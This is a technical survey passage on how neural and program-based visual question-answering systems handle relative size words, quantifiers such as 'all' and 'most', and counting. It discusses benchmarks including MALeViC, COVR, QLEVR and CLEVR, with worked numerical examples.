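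Suppose a scene contains a red square with an area of 80, two other squares with areas of 40 and 60, and a circle with an area of 120. Among the squares, the threshold is T = 80 − 0.29 × 40 = 68.4, so the red square is a big square. Among all the shapes, T = 120 − 0.29 × 80 = 96.8, so the same square is a small object.

The dataset has four tasks, each with 16,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Pezzelle and Fernández tested three end-to-end models. The table gives average test accuracy for FiLM and for a network with two rounds of attention over the image.

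| Task | Example | Attention network | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative, one kind of shape in the picture | The yellow triangle is the biggest triangle | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Big or small, one kind of shape | The white square is a small square | 93.1% | 85.5% |
| Big or small among all objects, mixed shapes | The red circle is a big object | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Big or small for its shape, mixed shapes | The white rectangle is a big rectangle | 77.5% | 87.9% |

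Superlatives were the easiest task. A plain network without attention got 80.7% of them right, though it did barely better than guessing on the other three tasks. But the queried object was always compared with everything in the picture, and it was always either the biggest or the smallest. The task therefore did not require a model to pick out a subset and then find its largest member, as "the largest of the small cubes" does.

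No model can be perfectly accurate on the other tasks, because k varies. A model that always used 0.29 would score about 97%. FiLM's 93.3% is close to that, so it had learned to approximate the threshold well over a whole picture. Its 87.9% on the last task is harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the threshold and only checked whether the object was the biggest or smallest of its shape would score 92%.

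To rule out that shortcut, Pezzelle and Fernández made a harder version of the last task that never asks about the biggest or smallest object of a shape. FiLM's accuracy fell to 65.1% and the attention network's to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. FiLM's best run reached 73%, and most of its errors were on objects close to the threshold, where people would disagree too. So FiLM had learned something about what counts as big within a class, but not reliably.

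### "Big" with a new noun

The last MALeViC experiment tests whether a model can combine size words and nouns in new pairs. In training, "big" appeared only with circles and rectangles, and "small" only with squares and triangles. The test swapped these pairings, with sentences such as "The red square is a big square".

| Model | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 60.8% | 40.4% |
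| Attention network | 78.1% | 23.5% |
| FiLM | 84.9% | 15.3% |

FiLM's two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, so it was wrong on the new pairings about as often as it had been right on the familiar ones. Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that the models learned one rule per noun. For circles, FiLM seems to have answered "true" whenever the circle was big enough, whatever the adjective, so it also accepted "The red circle is a small circle" when the circle was big.

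SQOOP with one partner per character had the same flaw. If "circle" always comes with "big" in training, the adjective is redundant and a model can ignore it without losing anything. This makes the experiment a severe test, and it covers only end-to-end models. A module network with a "big" module that received the set of circles from another module would be less likely to tie the two words together, much as the tree was on SQOOP, but Pezzelle and Fernández did not test one, so this is a guess. They point out that four-year-olds manage the combination, judging whether something is tall relative to the group that the noun names.

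### Relative size in modular systems

Separate modules do not help if a module's input leaves out the comparison class. In LEFT and NeSyCoCo, the network for a property takes the features of one object at a time, so its score for "small" can't depend on the other objects in the scene. When Kamali and colleagues examined NeSyCoCo's errors on ReaSCAN, a dataset of grid-world instructions where size is relative, they concluded that the system did poorly on size words because it handled them with single-object functions.

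NeSyCoCo still got between 98.5% and 98.9% right on the three test sets whose new combinations involve size, such as a small cylinder. This is presumably because an object's absolute size is usually a good enough clue.

Some recent systems have dedicated operators for relative size or position. *VIRO* has one function that filters objects by relative size, as "big" or "small", and another that returns the closest or farthest object. *GeoSelect* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) finds objects in aerial photographs from descriptions such as "the second court from the left". A language model writes a program without seeing the picture, a detector proposes candidates, and fixed rules run the program. The rules include maximum, minimum and "nth" operators.

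Their maximum works on the candidates that earlier steps have left:

new score of candidate j = e^(β uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(β uₖ)

Here uⱼ is the candidate's position along an axis, such as left to right, and β is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the positions. The new scores replace the old ones instead of being combined with them. Jiang and colleagues explain that the rightmost of several ships on the left side therefore isn't penalised for being rightmost. Cube C had that problem when it had to be both "small" and "large". Applied to the sizes of the three small cubes (2, 3 and 4), the same formula would give scores of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.72.

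The formula excludes a candidate from the comparison class only if its score is exactly zero. A learned "small" network would rarely give cube D exactly zero, and if D stayed in the class, the formula would select it. Soft scores make concepts trainable, but a system that combined them with this formula would need some kind of cut-off.

GeoSelect's outlines overlapped the correct ones by 58.9% on average on one benchmark, more than twice the best earlier result from a method not trained on the task. With the same detector, its rules beat a selector that matches images to text, mainly on descriptions involving position or several steps, and the two were almost level on descriptions that used only attributes. But the operators are hand-written, so these results don't show that a system learned what a superlative means. GeoSelect also ranks by position, not size, and Jiang and colleagues exclude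 "largest" and "smaller than" from what it covers.

Few studies directly test superlatives and ordinals in modular systems. *OrdinalBench* (2026) uses simple synthetic images like CLEVR's and asks about ordinal positions, including positions beyond 100, paths through mazes and counting in steps, but it tests end-to-end vision-language models. No published experiment seems to train modules on "large" and "small" and then test them on "the largest of the small cubes" with correct programs. Such a test would distinguish a missing operator from a failure to write the right program.

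## Quantifiers: COVR and QLEVR

"All", "some", "no" and "most" are quantifiers, words that describe how much of one set lies inside another. "All the cubes are red" is true when the set of cubes lies entirely inside the set of red things. Like "largest", a quantifier applies to a group, so a network can't evaluate it from one object alone. But a system that already recognises cubes and red things needs only an operator that combines the two to evaluate this sentence, not a new concept.

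### Four quantifiers on one scene

With soft scores and LEFT's rules, where "and" takes the smaller score, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign, the four quantifiers become:

| Sentence | What the program checks | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Some cubes are red | at least one object is a cube and red | largest score for "cube and red" |
| No cubes are red | the sentence above is false | the same score with its sign reversed |
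| All the cubes are red | every object is red if it is a cube | smallest score for "not a cube, or red" |
| Most cubes are red | red cubes outnumber the other cubes | count of "cube and red" > count of "cube and not red" |

"All cubes are red" needs the conditional "if it is a cube, then it is red", which is equivalent to "it is not a cube, or it is red". If the program used "and" instead, it would check whether everything in the scene is a red cube, so a single sphere would make the sentence false.

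Suppose a scene contains two red cubes (A and B), a blue cube (C) and a blue sphere (D). The first two rows of scores are invented, and the rest follow from the rules.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube | 4 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| red | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| cube and red | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| not a cube, or red | 3 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| cube and not red | −3 | −2 | 3 | −4 |

"Some cubes are red" scores 3, the largest score in the third row, which is a probability of 0.95. "No cubes are red" scores −3. "All the cubes are red" scores −3, the smallest score in the fourth row, because C is a blue cube. The sphere scores 4 in that row because an object that isn't a cube can't be an exception.

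For "most", the executor converts the scores to probabilities and sums them. The third row gives 0.95 + 0.88 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 1.90 red cubes, and the last row gives 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.95 + 0.02 = 1.14 other cubes. The first count is larger, so the answer is "yes". The true counts are 2 and 1, so the small errors in the soft counts narrowed the gap from 1 to 0.76.

### Why "most" needs counting

If cube B were blue, "most cubes are red" would change from true to false, while "some cubes are red" would stay true and "all" and "no" would stay false. The answer for "most" therefore can't be worked out from the answers to the other three. One red cube proves "some" and one blue cube refutes "all", but "most" can't be decided from a single cube.

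Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, explain that first-order logic can express "some", "all" and "no" but not "most". A formula can express "at least two red cubes" by requiring two different ones. For scenes of at most ten objects, as in CLEVR, a very long formula could list every case in which red cubes are the majority, but no single formula works for scenes of every size. LEFT avoids this limit because its notation adds "count" to the logic. Another method, which uses no numbers, pairs each red cube with a cube of another colour until one group runs out, then checks whether any red cubes are left over. This pairing also requires an operation beyond "all" and "some".

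CLEVR's operators can express "all the cubes are red" by checking that the number of cubes equals the number of red cubes. For a system trained on CLEVR, "all" is therefore a new combination of known parts. "Most" is more awkward because CLEVR has no "not" operator, so the program would have to collect the cubes of every other colour and compare their number with the number of red cubes.

### COVR: known quantifiers in new combinations

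*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tests quantifiers on photographs. It has about 262,000 examples, each with a question or statement, up to five photographs and a program. Software filled in 15 templates from the photographs' scene graphs, and crowd workers checked every test question. The programs include operators for "all", "some" and "none", but not for "most".

Each question comes with distracting images. A question about a man in jeans catching a frisbee might come with pictures of a man catching a ball and a woman catching a frisbee, so a model can't skip part of the description. When the training questions came with random images instead, accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 67.6% to 56.9%.

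COVR's compositional splits remove certain combinations from training and test only on those. In one split, training includes "No man that is next to a horse is standing", which applies a quantifier to a longer description, and "All birds are black", which applies "all" to a plain noun. The test applies "all" to longer descriptions, as in "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black". Other splits leave 250 examples of the tested kind in training.

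The models were VisualBERT and ViLBERT, two end-to-end transformers pretrained on images and text. Bogin and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over guessing from the text each model achieved:

generalisation score = (split − text only) / (ordinary − text only)

Here "split" is the accuracy of the model trained without the combination, "ordinary" is its accuracy after training on a random sample of the same size, and "text only" is the accuracy of a model that doesn't see the images. For "all" with a longer description, VisualBERT's score is (57.7 − 50.8) / (77.3 − 50.8) = 26%. In the table, a split is hard if its score is 70% or less, the threshold Bogin and colleagues use.

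| Held out of training | Examples left | VisualBERT, split | VisualBERT, ordinary | Score, VisualBERT | Score, ViLBERT | Hard for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" with a longer description | 0 | 57.7% | 77.3% | 26% | 54% | both |
| every quantifier | 250 | 55.8% | 78.1% | 18% | 53% | both |
| any quantifier with a longer description | 250 | 60.4% | 78.1% | 35% | 61% | both |
| "all" | 250 | 69.2% | 75.2% | 76% | 43% | ViLBERT |
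| "Do all X have the same colour?" and similar | 0 | 71.2% | 76.9% | 78% | 42% | ViLBERT |
| counting with a longer description | 0 | 74.1% | 82.2% | 81% | 76% | neither |
| counting with an attribute ("3 black dogs") | 0 | 58.7% | 62.6% | 82% | 77% | neither |
| selected pairs of content words | 0 | 69.3% | 71.0% | 93% | 95% | neither |

Every quantifier split is hard for at least one model, while counting combines well with longer descriptions. The meaning of "all" may explain part of this. With "some" and "no", the description and the final property play the same role. For example, "no man next to a horse is standing" is false if any one thing is a man, next to a horse and standing. A model can therefore learn to search for something that fits all the words. With "all", the description determines which objects to check, and every one of them must have the final property, so the search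 strategy can give the wrong answer. A model that has seen longer descriptions only with "some" and "no" could have answered those questions without separating the two roles.

Bogin and colleagues suggest that VisualBERT did better on "all" alone than on every quantifier at once because it could build on many examples of "some" and "none". ViLBERT's results don't fit this explanation, since it scored 43% on "all" alone and 53% on every quantifier at once.

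The worst results did not involve quantifiers. Both models scored 0% on yes-or-no questions like "Is the towel pink?" after training on questions like "Is the table dark or tan?", presumably because they answered with a colour. People correctly answered 91.9% of a sample of COVR questions that had been reworded into natural English. VisualBERT, trained on every kind of question, got 57.9% on the reworded test set.

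### Program-based and end-to-end systems on the same tests

COVR's first experiments included no system that runs programs. Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022) added one in *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*. A fine-tuned language model writes the program, a detector turns each photograph into a scene graph, and a fixed executor runs the program on the scene graphs.

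Zhu and colleagues first had to redesign COVR's programs, because the program generator can't write an operator that never occurs in training. For example, they split "choose_name" into "choose" and "name", which both occur in training. They treated the quantifiers in the same way. "Some" became "map" with "or", which tests each object and joins the results. "All" became "map" with "and", and "none" became "some" with "not" in front. With the original programs, the system scored 0% on all three held-out templates they tested, and with the redesigned ones it scored between 25% and 46%.

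The table shows a typical result from each of the four tests used to compare the two approaches. The program-based system uses the language model T5 to generate programs.

| Test | End-to-end model | Before | After | Program-based, before | Program-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the images and adding unrelated ones | VisualBERT | 72.1% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| Swapping an object in the question (GQA) | VinVL | 89.1% | 73.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
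| Counting with a longer description, held out (COVR) | VisualBERT | 82.2% | 74.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Training on GQA, testing on VQA: yes/no | LXMERT | 90.6% | 86.4% | 78.6% | 52.0% |
| Training on GQA, testing on VQA: open questions | LXMERT | 81.8% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 8.3% |

In the first test, the researchers asked each question about one relevant image at a time, surrounded by random images, and combined the answers. VisualBERT answered "no" to 93% of the yes-or-no questions in this form. The program-based system is almost certain to pass, because an unrelated image contains nothing that matches the description.

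In the quantifier version of the second test, Zhu and colleagues replaced "all" in COVR questions with "either none or only some", which reverses the answer. VisualBERT fell from 80.2% to 36.2%, mostly because it kept its old answer. A program-based system with GPT-2 as its program generator fell from 78.0% to 55.1%. After training on five examples of the new wording, the program-based system with T5 as its generator reached 73.9% and VisualBERT reached 56.0%.

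The advantage disappeared when the wording changed but the meaning did not. When "at least" was replaced with "no less than" in counting questions, VisualBERT's accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 54.0%, but that of a program-based system with BART, another language model, fell from 48.9% to 23.7%. The program-based system had to produce a correct program for a phrase it had never seen, while VisualBERT could apparently answer without relying much on the phrase.

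The program-based systems were also weaker on the one quantifier split in Zhu and colleagues' COVR comparison, "Do all dogs have the same colour?" The T5 version fell from 70.5% to 44.8%, while VisualBERT fell only from 76.9% to 71.2%. They point out that the question resembles training questions about whether two particular dogs have the same colour, which helps a model that relies on wording, but the two questions need different programs. Even with correct scene graphs, the program-based system scored only 48.4%, so the problem was its program generator. They did not report results for "all" with a longer description, the combination on which VisualBERT did badly.

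On ordinary "all" questions, by contrast, perception caused most of the errors. The program-based systems got 98% to 99% right with correct scene graphs and 77% to 78% with detected ones.

Perception also explains the failure on VQA, which has human-written questions. About 80% of the programs for open questions stopped because the executor couldn't find an object they named, compared with 5% on GQA. A program might look for a "mattress" that the detector had labelled "bed", much like the "ball" and "sphere" problem in CLEVR-SYN. When Zhu and colleagues checked 40 VQA examples by hand, more than three quarters of the programs were correct, and fewer than a tenth needed a new operator. So the operators largely carried over to VQA, but the fixed list of object names often didn't match the words in the questions. NePTune has no fixed list of concepts, so it should be less prone to this mismatch.

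### QLEVR: 27 quantifiers at once

*QLEVR* (Li and Søgaard, 2022) covers a wider range of quantifiers than COVR. It has 27, including "most", "some but not all", "all but at least two" and "fewer than two thirds". The dataset contains 100,000 computer-rendered images of objects on a desk, some standing on marble or wooden shapes, and almost a million true-or-false questions. Questions contain up to four quantifiers, and most are 30 or 40 words long.

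Li and Søgaard tested MAC, the end-to-end model that gets almost 99% on CLEVR, against BERT, a language model that saw only the questions.

| Quantifier | BERT, no image | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| all | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| some | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| no | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| most | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| at least a given fraction | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| all 27 quantifiers | 65.8% | 66.5% |

MAC gained less than a point from seeing the image. Both models beat the 50% expected from guessing because questions that describe their objects in more detail are more likely to have the answer "false". Li and Søgaard conclude that "all", "most" and "some" are harder than quantifiers with numbers, but BERT's scores vary in much the same way without any image. The differences may therefore reflect how easy each kind of question is to guess.

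QLEVR also can't show that quantifiers caused the failure. To answer "Are most of the metal cubes on the brown wooden plane?", a model must find the plane, recognise the cubes and judge which of them stand on it. MAC could fail at any of these steps before it has to apply "most". A program-based system given the correct scene graphs would separate the possible causes, but Li and Søgaard did not test one.

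There seem to be no QLEVR results for the vision-language models of 2025 or 2026. COVR is now used mainly through COVR-10, a text-only descendant that tests whether a system can write programs containing structures absent from its training. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) reports that a language model wrote exactly the right program 24.6% of the time when given randomly chosen worked examples, and 66.7% when an earlier method, Cover-LS, chose them. The choice of examples evidently matters a great deal to the program generator, but COVR-10 doesn't test the executor because it has no images.

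### "Most" as an estimate

A network without a counting operator can learn something close to the meaning of "most". Kuhnle and Copestake trained FiLM on pictures of up to 15 coloured shapes with captions such as "More than half the red shapes are squares", and it reached about 99% accuracy. They then tested it on pictures with only two groups of shapes of nearly equal size.

FiLM's accuracy fell as the groups became closer in size. With randomly placed shapes, it was 100% at a ratio of 1:2, 97% at 3:4, 91% at 5:6 and 85% at 7:8. People show the same pattern when they see a picture too briefly to count. They then rely on the approximate number system, whose estimates follow Weber's law. Under this law, how easily we can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not on the difference between them. People reach 75% accuracy at a ratio of about 7:8, and FiLM did so at about 9:10. The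 pattern held for pictures with up to 21 shapes, more than FiLM had seen in training.

Kuhnle and Copestake also arranged the shapes to test whether FiLM was pairing them off. Placing each shape next to one from the other group should make pairing easier, but accuracy did not improve. Separating the groups should make pairing harder, and accuracy at a 7:8 ratio fell from 85% to 72% for the model trained on many quantifiers, though the effect was weaker for one trained only on "more than half" and "less than half". FiLM therefore seems mainly to estimate and compare quantities. Near-equal groups were rare in training, which may account for some of the decline.

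If the objects are detected correctly, an executor that counts them is as accurate when the ratio between the two numbers being compared is 7:8 as when it is 1:2. FiLM had no built-in counting operator, and the one it learned becomes unreliable when the numbers are close.

### Must quantifiers be built in?

In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) asked a similar question about "and", "or", "more" and "fewer". They trained MAC, which has no built-in logic or definitions of these words, on ordinary CLEVR questions and tested it on simple question forms that CLEVR doesn't use, such as "Are there more of the cubes than the spheres?"

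The model answered more than 75% of the "more" and "fewer" questions correctly whenever the two groups differed in number, and did better the larger the difference. When the groups were equal, it did worse than chance. Removing questions about equal numbers from the training data didn't help. Portelance and colleagues suspect that CLEVR has too few examples of "more" and "fewer" with equal groups.

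In CLEVR, "or" always includes objects that fit both descriptions. MAC models learned this meaning at first, but later in training three of the five usually answered "no" when the objects fitted both. When every question containing "and" was removed from training, four of the five kept the inclusive meaning. The models seem to have learned "or" partly by contrast with "and", so their interpretation of it depended on which other words were in the training data.

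Portelance and colleagues did not test "all", "some" or "most", but MAC learned from answers alone to roughly compare two quantities, which is the main step in "most". A system can probably learn approximate meanings for quantifiers without having them built in. The argument for building them in depends on cases where an approximation fails, such as close counts, and on new combinations like those in COVR.

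Newer vision-language models have no built-in quantifiers either, and some still struggle with "all". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, asked ten open models questions such as "Are all cubes in the image blue in color?" Only two, the Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were almost perfect throughout. Many of the others tended to answer "no" even when every object had the property, and often did no better than chance on those questions. The bias was stronger when the input was a written description instead of a picture, so perception can't be the only cause.

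Even a correct operator may not match the way people talk. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models to describe the squares in pictures of squares and circles using "a few", "some", "many" or "most". People's use of "most" peaked when they judged that 91% to 100% of the shapes were squares. For two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, it peaked at 51% to 70%, which is closer to the logical definition. The options did not include "all", which may have led people to use "most" for higher percentages.

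"Many" and "a few" have no fixed definition to build in, because their thresholds, like that of "big", depend on context. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 human ratings of sentences with such words, covering 1,089 images. The number of objects influenced both people and vision-language models, but the models' results were inconsistent between judging sentences and producing them.

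## Counting kinds instead of objects, and other unusual uses of operators

Every "How many" question in CLEVR's training set asks for a number of objects. Most people can easily use the same words to count kinds. "How many wines does the shop sell?" can ask for the number of bottles or the number of different wines. Program-based systems have done well when the only change is a longer description of the objects to count, but they struggle when the things to count are not objects.

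### Counting in longer sentences

*Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced G2L2, which stores a syntactic type and a small program for each word instead of using a separate network to write programs. The type determines what the word can combine with, and the program represents its meaning. For example, "shiny" takes a set of objects on its right and returns a set, and its program is filter(x, shiny). Words such as "are" can have an empty entry that adds nothing.

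The question "How many cubes are right of the sphere?" builds up like this:

| Words | Type | Program |
|---|---|---|
| cubes | set of objects | filter(scene(), cube) |
| sphere | set of objects | filter(scene(), sphere) |
| right | takes a set on each side, gives a set | relate(x, y, right) |
| cubes right of the sphere | set of objects | relate(filter(scene(), cube), filter(scene(), sphere), right) |
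| how many | takes a set on its right, gives a number | count(x) |
| the whole question | number | count(relate(filter(scene(), cube), filter(scene(), sphere), right)) |

"Cubes" and "cubes right of the sphere" have the same type, so "how many" can combine with either. If G2L2 has learned to count from "How many cubes are there?", it doesn't have to learn anything more about counting to handle a set with a longer description.

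G2L2 still has to learn the types and programs, without being given programs or concept labels. Each word starts with ten candidate entries, each with a weight, that treat it as a noun, an adjective, a preposition, a counting word and so on. The probability of a reading of the sentence is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the entries it uses. Training raises the weights of entries used in readings that lead to right answers.

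Ten entries per word give far too many readings to run one by one, so G2L2 averages the partial results as it combines words. Suppose the first word means 1, and the next two words could each mean "add one" or "multiply by three". The four readings give 3, 4, 6 and 9, with an average of 5.5. G2L2 averages the results for the first two words, which gives 2.5, and then applies the third word to get 3.5 or 7.5. The average is again 5.5, with less computation. This method is exact for addition and multiplication but not for minimum and maximum, so G2L2 multiplies probabilities for "and", where LEFT takes the smaller score.

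To test counting, Mao and colleagues removed all counting questions longer than eight words from training and tested on them. Training still included long questions of other kinds, such as "What's the shape of the red object right of the cube?" Two similar tests, one for "purple" and one for "right", kept only short training questions containing the word. In the depth test, models trained on questions that identify the target through at most one other object, then answered questions that do so through two.

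| System | Ordinary questions | "Purple" | "Right" | Counting | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (end-to-end) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 90.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% |
| Attention-map modules | 98.0% | 89.6% | 49.9% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| NS-VQA | 98.6% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 81.8% | 50.5% |
| NS-CL | 98.9% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 18.9% | 81.6% |
| G2L2 | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 98.5% |

G2L2 is the only system that passes the counting and depth tests. Its executor is a slightly modified version of NS-CL's, so the 78-point difference on counting must come almost entirely from how the two systems produce programs. NS-CL's program generator was trained on counting only in short questions. When a longer question asked how many spheres lay to the right of the cube, the generator sometimes wrote a program that counted cubes instead.

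The attention-map modules and NS-VQA share a conventional program generator, which wrote the correct program for 70.8% of the counting questions but only 1.7% of the depth questions. NS-VQA still answered 50.5% of the depth questions correctly, mostly with wrong programs. On "right", the two systems received the same programs, but their scores differed by 50 points. Mao and colleagues attribute this gap to the relation module, which has six layers, compared with three in a filtering module, and probably needs more examples.

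G2L2 did equally well on SCAN, a dataset of written commands such as "turn left twice and run" that a system must convert into a sequence of actions. After training on sequences of at most 22 actions, it scored 100% on sequences of up to 48. This figure covers only the 74% of runs that reached perfect accuracy on the training data. The runs that failed had usually learned the wrong type for "and" or "after", so that "jump and run twice" could also mean doing both actions twice.

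G2L2's CLEVR result covers only 208 of the dataset's 425 question templates. G2L2 assumes that each word has a single entry, so Mao and colleagues dropped the templates that break this assumption, including questions with "same", questions that compare numbers and questions that refer back to an object with "it". G2L2 was therefore not tested on the phrases that models struggled with in CLOSURE. The assumption also means that "how many" can only take a set of objects, but counting colours requires it to take something else.

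### Counting colours

Suppose a scene contains two red cubes and one blue cube. The answer to "How many cubes are there?" is 3, and the answer to "How many colours are the cubes?" is 2. In LEFT's notation, the programs are:

- count(x, cube(x))
- count(c, exists(x, cube(x) and color(c, x)))

In the first program, x stands for an object. In the second, c stands for a colour, and the program counts the colours that at least one cube has. The "exists" step removes duplicates, so the program counts red once whether there is one red cube or ten. Without this step, the program would count pairs of a cube and its colour, and the answer would be 3 again.

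The scores below are invented, and the other values are calculated using LEFT's rules. All three objects score 5 for "cube", so "and" leaves the colour scores unchanged.

| Colour | Cube A | Cube B | Cube C | exists: the largest | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 3 | −4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| blue | −4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| each of the six other colours | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0.02 |

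The total is about 2.07, so the answer is 2.

Most executors for CLEVR cannot run this program. In G2L2, "count" accepts only a set of objects, and "query" returns the colour of one object. No function returns a list of colours, and none adds numbers, so the program can't check the eight colours one at a time and total the results. NS-CL (Mao et al., 2019) has the same kind of operators and the same limit.

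LEFT's published definitions are looser. Hsu and colleagues define "count" as the number of values of a variable that make an expression true, and do not restrict the variable to objects. LEFT already uses a variable for colours when it answers "What colour is the sphere?", with describe(c, color(c, iota(x, sphere(x)))). Together, these definitions allow the second program, but Hsu and colleagues do not report testing whether LEFT can count colours.

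There is also a way to get the answer with object variables alone:

count(x, cube(x) and not exists(y, cube(y) and same_color(x, y) and left(y, x)))

This counts a cube only if no cube of the same colour lies to its left, so it counts only the leftmost cube of each colour. LEFT learned every concept in it from CLEVR, so the question is a new combination of known parts. But a language model would have to come up with this method, and G2L2 couldn't use it because it has no "not" operator.

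Tensor-passing modules have the opposite problem. All of them accept and return tensors of the same size, so the program count(query_color(…)) would run without an error. But the "count" module never received a colour module's output in training, and nothing suggests that it would return the number of colours. The task is easiest for a system that writes Python, like ViperGPT, because Python's sets discard duplicates. The program would still count one colour twice if the vision model labelled one cube "red" and another of the same colour "dark red".

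Counting pairs is harder than counting colours. To answer "How many pairs of cubes have the same colour?", a program needs two variables, and LEFT's "count" handles one at a time. Counting over x gives a separate number for each y rather than a total. Even a rule that added these numbers up would count each pair twice, as A and B and as B and A.

No published experiment seems to isolate questions like these in module networks. The nearest direct test uses general vision-language models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduced BedBench, whose images show an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. One task is to count the object's distinct colours, another to count all its blocks, and a third to count the blocks of each colour.

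Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, averaged 49.0% on the number of colours, and 59.2% when allowed to reason at length. On the total number of blocks they averaged 37.4%, which fell to 19.8% with reasoning. Counting kinds seems no harder for these models than counting objects, and it may be easier because a model can list the colours in words as it finds them. Blocks also hide one another in these images, whereas a model needs to see only one block of a colour to count that colour.

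The third task was by far the hardest. The best of the 16 models, which did not include the newest frontier models, got 7.2% right, against 93.3% for people. An answer counts only if the number for every colour is correct, so this score isn't comparable with those for the other two tasks. Some errors came from deciding where one colour ends and the next begins. When the researchers laid the same blocks out as flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and to 89.8% once they treated gold and yellow as one colour. Counting kinds by colour requires deciding which shades are the same colour, and in CLEVR this is already decided because it uses eight fixed colours.

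### Small scores add up

Soft counting adds up probabilities, so its errors add up too. If n objects fit the description with an average probability p, and m objects don't fit but still get an average probability q, then

soft count = n × p + m × q

The true count is n, so the error is m × q − n × (1 − p). Objects that don't fit add to the total, and objects that do fit add too little when their probabilities are below 1.

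Take a scene of ten objects with no green cubes and no purple spheres, and the question "Are there as many green cubes as purple spheres?" The answer is yes, since both counts are zero. Suppose each object gets a probability of 0.05 for "green cube" and practically zero for "purple sphere". A probability of 0.05 is a raw score of about −2.9, which is a fairly clear "no" for each object. Yet the ten of them add up to 0.5, and LEFT's equality rule gives

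σ(8 × (0.25 − |0.5 − 0|)) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12

so the executor answers "no" with 88% confidence, although it was right about every object. Half that drift, or 0.025 per object, would already put the answer at 50%. The comparison goes wrong only because the two counts drifted by different amounts. If both had drifted by 0.5, the errors would have cancelled.

Errors can also cancel within a single count. In an example from the G2L2 paper, three objects have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 for "cube" and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for "shiny". Multiplying each object's two probabilities gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.81, which add up to 0.97, close to the correct count of 1. The two wrong objects contribute 0.16, which nearly offsets the 0.19 missing from the right one.

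Multiplication reduces the upward drift, because the product of two low scores is very small. But it also lowers the scores of objects that fit, and lowers them further with each extra word. If a scene has three large red metal cubes and each scores 0.95 for each of the four words, each cube ends up at 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The total is 2.44, which rounds to 2. Taking the minimum of each cube's four scores would give a total of 2.85, which rounds to 3.

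On CLEVR this hardly matters, since LEFT answers almost every question correctly. Its training includes many counting questions, which push the scores of non-matching objects far below zero. The risk is greater when the scores are less certain, as with a newly learned word, or when there are more things to add up. If a hundred absent colours each contributed 0.05, the program that counts colours would report about five too many. Overlapping names would also inflate the count, because a cube that fits both "blue" and "navy" counts as two colours.

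Ordinary counting in photographs has this problem because object detectors propose many overlapping boxes. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) point out that 20 boxes with a 5% probability each add up to one object that isn't there. They compared three kinds of counting module. The simplest adds up the probabilities. The second, with fewer than 300 trainable numbers, learns to ignore unlikely boxes and merge overlapping ones. The third is a small neural network that also receives the boxes' visual features, so it is much more flexible.

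### Changing what counts as one thing

All of this assumes that the system knows what the objects are. Bergen, Bahdanau and O'Donnell (2021), in *Jointly Learning Truth-Conditional Denotations and Groundings using Parallel Attention*, made that a matter of learning too. They kept NS-CL's operators, with some changes to the formulas, but replaced its pretrained object detector with a part that learns from questions and answers which regions of an image to treat as objects. The model works as follows:

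1. It makes a map of where the image seems to have something in the foreground, and starts one attention map at each peak.
2. It refines all the attention maps together over several rounds. Each one receives a record of which parts of the image the others have left free, which discourages two maps from settling on the same object.
3. Each attention map yields one candidate object, with a score h between 0 and 1 for whether it is an object at all.
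4. Whenever the executor applies "and", it includes h among the scores and takes the smallest. A candidate with h near zero therefore drops out of every later step, including counts.

With CLEVR's ground-truth programs, the model answered 98.9% of ordinary questions correctly. Bergen and colleagues then trained it on altered versions of CLEVR with the same images and wording but different answers.

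In one version, red objects count as part of the background. If a scene has two red cubes and one blue cube, the answer to "How many cubes are there?" is 1. For this version, Bergen and colleagues left out questions that contain the word "red". In another version, all the cubes in a scene form a single object, which has a colour or size only if all the cubes share it. The answer for the same scene is again 1, because the three cubes count as one object. This version used only questions without spatial relations.

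| Altered answers | All questions | Questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects don't count | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| All cubes are one object | 98.8% | 90.1% |

The second column matters most, because a model that had learned the ordinary meanings would get those questions wrong. The attention maps are consistent with the scores. The model trained to ignore red did not attend to red objects, and in the other model a single attention map covered all the cubes in a scene.

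"Count" computed the same sum in both versions. Its answers changed because the training answers had changed the inputs to the sum, so neither the word "cube" nor the operator's name determined the meaning. In this model, the operators are fixed formulas and only the concepts and objects can shift. In a network with learned operator modules, the meaning of "count" could shift too.

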